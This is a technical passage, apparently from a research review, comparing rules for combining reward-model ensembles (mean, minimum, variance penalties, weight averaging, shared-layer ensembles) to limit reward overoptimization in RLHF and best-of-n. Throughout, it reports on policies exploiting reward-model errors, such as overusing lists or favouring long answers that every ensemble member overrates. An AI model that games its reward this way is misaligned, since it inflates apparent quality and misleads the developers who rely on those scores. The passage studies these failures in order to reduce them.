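Write r̄ for the mean of the k scores and s for their standard deviation. The common rules choose different answers:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Choice |
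|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 | A |
| Median | middle score | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | C |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, r_k) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − s | 0.00 | 1.26 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | r̄ − λs² | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.54 | A |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.2 | r̄ − λs² | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.47 | C |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | r̄ − λs² | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.28 | B |
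| Weighted mean, model 1 at a quarter of the weight | Σwⱼrⱼ / Σwⱼ | 1.29 | 1.44 | 1.53 | C |

The scores alone don't show which choice is right. If model 1 scores A highly because of a real merit that the other models' scores don't reflect, the mean selects the best answer and the cautious rules reject it.

The mean reduces noise that differs from model to model, but one extreme score can still decide the winner. Extreme scores have little effect on the median, but if the noise is normally distributed, the median of five models is only about as precise as the mean of three or four. The minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five models and 1.54 below it with ten, so adding models makes it more conservative.

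A penalty on disagreement changes the choice only when the models disagree more about some answers to a prompt than about others. The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so with λ = 0.1 the rule would switch from A to C. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem.

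Both penalties need centred scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) reports variances across ten reward models, apparently the ten scoring layers described earlier. On reasoning questions, the average variance was 4.71 for the raw score of the preferred answer but only 0.09 for its margin over the rejected one. If the two answers have independent errors of equal size, each contributes about 0.045 to the variance of the margin, and about 99% of the raw variance comes from offsets that don't affect which answer scores higher. On ordinary chat, the same calculation gives about 72%.

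A weighted mean can give less influence to unreliable models. If the models' errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to their error variances, so the weights in the example correspond to model 1 having four times the error variance of each other model. Estimating those variances requires an anchor, because we can't tell from the scores alone whether model 1 or the other four are wrong.

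### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

The most encouraging results come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, using different fine-tuning seeds, and tested best-of-n with n up to 12,500.

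The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy (flipped) labels. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when they used the minimum or the variance penalty, but they did see it when they used the mean with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between the models rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Caution helped because the policy trained against the mean had evidently moved toward answers that some of the models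 overrated.

Ensembles of four and five models usually performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues tested similar rules with human preference pairs and found smaller, less dependable benefits. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble consists of five 770-million-parameter models. With a single model, the best of 64 scored higher 79.2% of the time on average.

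| Rule | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Median | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Minimum | 81.3% | 84.1% |

Switching from fine-tuning seeds to pretraining seeds adds 3.6 points to the mean, but the best and worst rules for the same kind of ensemble differ by less than 1 point. Among the summary models, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean. At 220 million parameters this held for both kinds of ensemble, but at 770 million it held only for fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2 judge answers chosen with 3-billion-parameter models. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, but the differences between kinds of ensemble were significant only for summaries.

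In reinforcement learning, the advantage of pretraining seeds was less consistent. It was large for the 770-million-parameter summary models, as described earlier. But with 3-billion-parameter models and β = 0.01, the policies scored 1.73 with a single model, 2.36 with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds and 2.37 with the mean of five pretraining seeds, so fine-tuning seeds alone gave nearly all of the improvement. At 220 million parameters, every rule ended with a negative score. Ensembles also did not remove reward hacks that all their members shared, such as the overuse of lists.

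A larger reward model sometimes works better than an ensemble. In best-of-64, a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time, slightly more than the best ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models. But in reinforcement learning with β = 0.01, the mean of five smaller models from separate pretraining runs scored 2.04, against 1.73 for the larger model. Agreement between T5 reward models hardly improved with size, so a larger model may choose better answers and still disagree with others trained on the same preferences.

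### Why the two studies differ

The kind of ensemble can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which was the weaker option in the T5 experiments. Four other features of the designs probably matter more:

- **The source of the labels.** The gold model defined quality and also judged the results, so its own biases could never count as errors. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of answer, whereas human labels can consistently favor longer ones. The synthetic experiment therefore contained mostly the kind of error that averaging can reduce.
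- **The source of the answers.** Coste and colleagues took their training pairs from the same starting policy that they later optimized. The human preference pairs came from other models, so the T5 reward models had to judge less familiar answers from the beginning.
- **The length of training.** Coste and colleagues usually trained policies for 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000, roughly to convergence, and point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the reward model fully.
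- **The search for hacks.** Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the text itself, such as its length and format, which an automatic score can miss.

Neither study changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles improve best-of-n, and they differ mainly on how much ensembles protect a policy during reinforcement learning.

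### Recent comparisons of combining rules

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules in their 2026 test on grade-school math, described earlier. The mean of five models beat single models by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

| Rule | Problems solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared biases | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
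| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on estimated error covariance | 13 |

The three highest-scoring rules beat the mean by one problem. The interval for that difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so confirming an advantage of this size would take roughly 1,500 problems. The rules differed more in how much they overstated quality. Every alternative except covariance weighting overstated it more than the mean did, and the best single model did so by 0.104 points.

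This evidence covers only one task and one small language model, which solved just 3% of the problems. For most of the problems, none of the 32 solutions was correct, so no rule could have succeeded. Differences between the rules might be clearer with a stronger language model.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, compared rules during reinforcement learning, using reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Their method copies parts of one network into several "experts", trains them on preference pairs, and merges them back into a single network. GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from the resulting policies. The policy trained with the best merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained with the plain mean and lost 17.6%; the rest were ties. It won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the minimum, and won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance penalty. By this indirect comparison, the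 plain mean was again the strongest of the three standard rules.

In the same experiment, training an ensemble of four models took about 4 hours instead of 1, and scoring a batch of 32 answers took 1.54 seconds instead of 0.38.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Weight averaging avoids most of the cost of scoring with several models. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune M copies of one pretrained model and average each weight across the copies:

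φ(combined) = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the weights of the reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay close enough that the averaged network is at least as accurate as the originals are on average. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model.

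Weight averaging also weakens rare features more than score averaging does. Suppose a reward model multiplies a feature by two weights in succession, and both are 1 if the model has learned to use the feature and 0 if it hasn't. If only one of five models has learned it, averaging the scores gives the feature a strength of 1/5, while averaging the weights gives 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. A feature that all five models have learned keeps its full strength either way. In the earlier example, if model 1's extra 5 points for answer A came from a feature that only model 1 had learned, weight averaging would give A a combined score of 1.2 instead of 2.0, and C would win.

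Real networks are more complicated, but an experiment supports the idea. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, then compared a weight-averaged model with an average of the individual models' scores. The weight-averaged model fitted the flipped labels less closely and was more accurate on summaries unlike the training data.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained against the weight average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the preference labels. The experiments don't show whether weight averaging beats a full ensemble, because the score-averaging baseline had only two members. Averaging the weights of ten models delayed overoptimization but didn't improve the best result, possibly because the four additional models were less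 accurate.

Weight averaging can't reduce disagreement caused by the pretraining seed, because all the copies must share a pretrained model. That seed was the larger source of noise in the 770-million-parameter summary models. Averaging also leaves the developer with one score and no measure of disagreement. Ramé and colleagues expect it to preserve any bias the copies share, such as a preference for long summaries.

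### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Another way to save computation is to give one network several scoring layers. The network processes each answer only once, and the extra layers add almost no computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three scoring layers on a 1.3-billion-parameter network, with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In ordinary training against one model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. It fell less with the three-layer version. The paper's reason for using three layers was that earlier work had found no gain from more, although Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from a fourth model.

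Low-rank adapters allow more variation between ensemble members than separate scoring layers do, because each adapter can change the network's intermediate calculations. Fu and Xue cite a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers. Adapters take little storage, but each member has to process the answer separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead.

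Neither kind of ensemble averages out errors from the pretrained network its members share. Agreement among the members will therefore be misleadingly high, so a developer who uses an ensemble should measure its agreement with a reward model built on a different pretrained network.

### Using disagreement in policy training

Banerjee and colleagues leave the average score unchanged and adjust the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They multiply the penalty for each answer by the variance σ² of the reward models' scores for it:

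r̄(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

A variance-aware penalty lets the policy move quickly toward answers on which the reward models agree and only slowly toward the others. One experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with this penalty to 80 trained with an ordinary one, using the average of ten reward models as the score. Quality, as measured by a separate reward model, varied less among the policies trained with the variance-aware penalty.

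The smaller spread could simply be the result of a stronger penalty. The ordinary version of the published algorithm replaces σ² with 1, while the ten models' raw scores had average variances of 4.2 to 5.6 on benchmark answers. Unless the researchers rescaled the variances, the new penalty was several times as strong on average, and policies that stay closer to their starting point will vary less anyway. Much of that variance also came from offsets, which don't indicate how reliable particular answers are. A fairer comparison would use centred scores and give both methods the same average penalty.

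The theory is stronger in the other paper by Banerjee and colleagues. They define risk as the chance that optimization fails to improve the policy's true quality. For small changes to the policy, they prove that the update with the lowest risk takes the covariance of the reward errors into account. If errors on different answers are independent, the change in an answer's probability is proportional to

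(score − b) / σ²,

where b is a constant for the prompt that makes the changes add up to zero. In the small example b is 1.41, and the changes are proportional to 0.15 for A, −0.45 for B and 0.30 for C. A similar update that ignored variance would raise A and lower both B and C.

The proof assumes that the reward errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. It does not protect against a mistake that all the reward models make. Using it also requires estimating the error variances, and an estimate based on a few similar models may be too low.

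### Weaker optimization and better data

Optimizing less is the response that takes the least compute. In the T5 summary experiment, reducing n from 64 to 16 cuts the number of samples by three quarters and keeps 80% of the gain measured by reward models from other pretraining runs. But the share of the gain that transfers to those models hardly changes, so a smaller n limits the damage without making the scores more repeatable.

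Soft best-of-n, a less abrupt option, chooses one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a temperature that the developer sets. With T = 1 and the mean scores from the earlier example, it would choose A 45% of the time, B 25% and C 30%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends hedging like this because a larger n makes ordinary best-of-n more likely to choose an answer whose score is inflated by error. A high temperature also gives up some real improvement, so the developer needs an anchor to set it.

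Collecting better data is slower and more expensive, but it can correct errors that every model shares. The most useful new pairs separate features that occurred together in the old data. For example, if the better answer was nearly always longer, the developer should collect pairs in which it is shorter. Pairs from the current policy also help, because they cover the answers that the reward model has to judge. Relabelling disputed pairs helps where the original labels were wrong.

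Ensembles can also add to the gain from more training data. Coste and colleagues found this when they varied the amount of data with 25% of the labels flipped.

### Matching the response to the disagreement

For most developers, a sensible default is to average the centred scores of several reward models, preferably ones from separate pretraining runs. The following table lists cases where another approach may be better. It combines results from different experiments, and no study has tested it as a whole.

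| Pattern of disagreement | Response |
|---|---|
| Raw scores differ, but centred scores agree | Centre the scores; no further change is necessary for best-of-n |
| Models disagree mostly on near-ties | Use the mean, or accept either answer |
| Models with different fine-tuning seeds disagree | Average their scores, or their weights if only one model can run at a time |
| Models agree within a pretraining run but not between runs | Average scores from separate pretraining runs; more fine-tuning seeds or weight averaging will help little |
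| One model gives a few answers far higher scores than the rest do | Check those answers against an anchor; try the median or a penalty on the standard deviation |
| One model is less accurate on every kind of answer | Give it less weight or drop it, using an anchor to decide |
| Disagreement grows during reinforcement learning | Strengthen the KL penalty or return to an earlier checkpoint, then collect pairs from the current policy |
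| Disagreement is concentrated in one topic | Collect pairs for that topic, and don't optimize on it until the models pass |
| People firmly prefer different answers | Decide whose preferences the score should follow; combining more models can't settle it |
| Models agree with each other but fail against an anchor | Change the data or the kind of model; no rule for combining these scores is likely to fix it |
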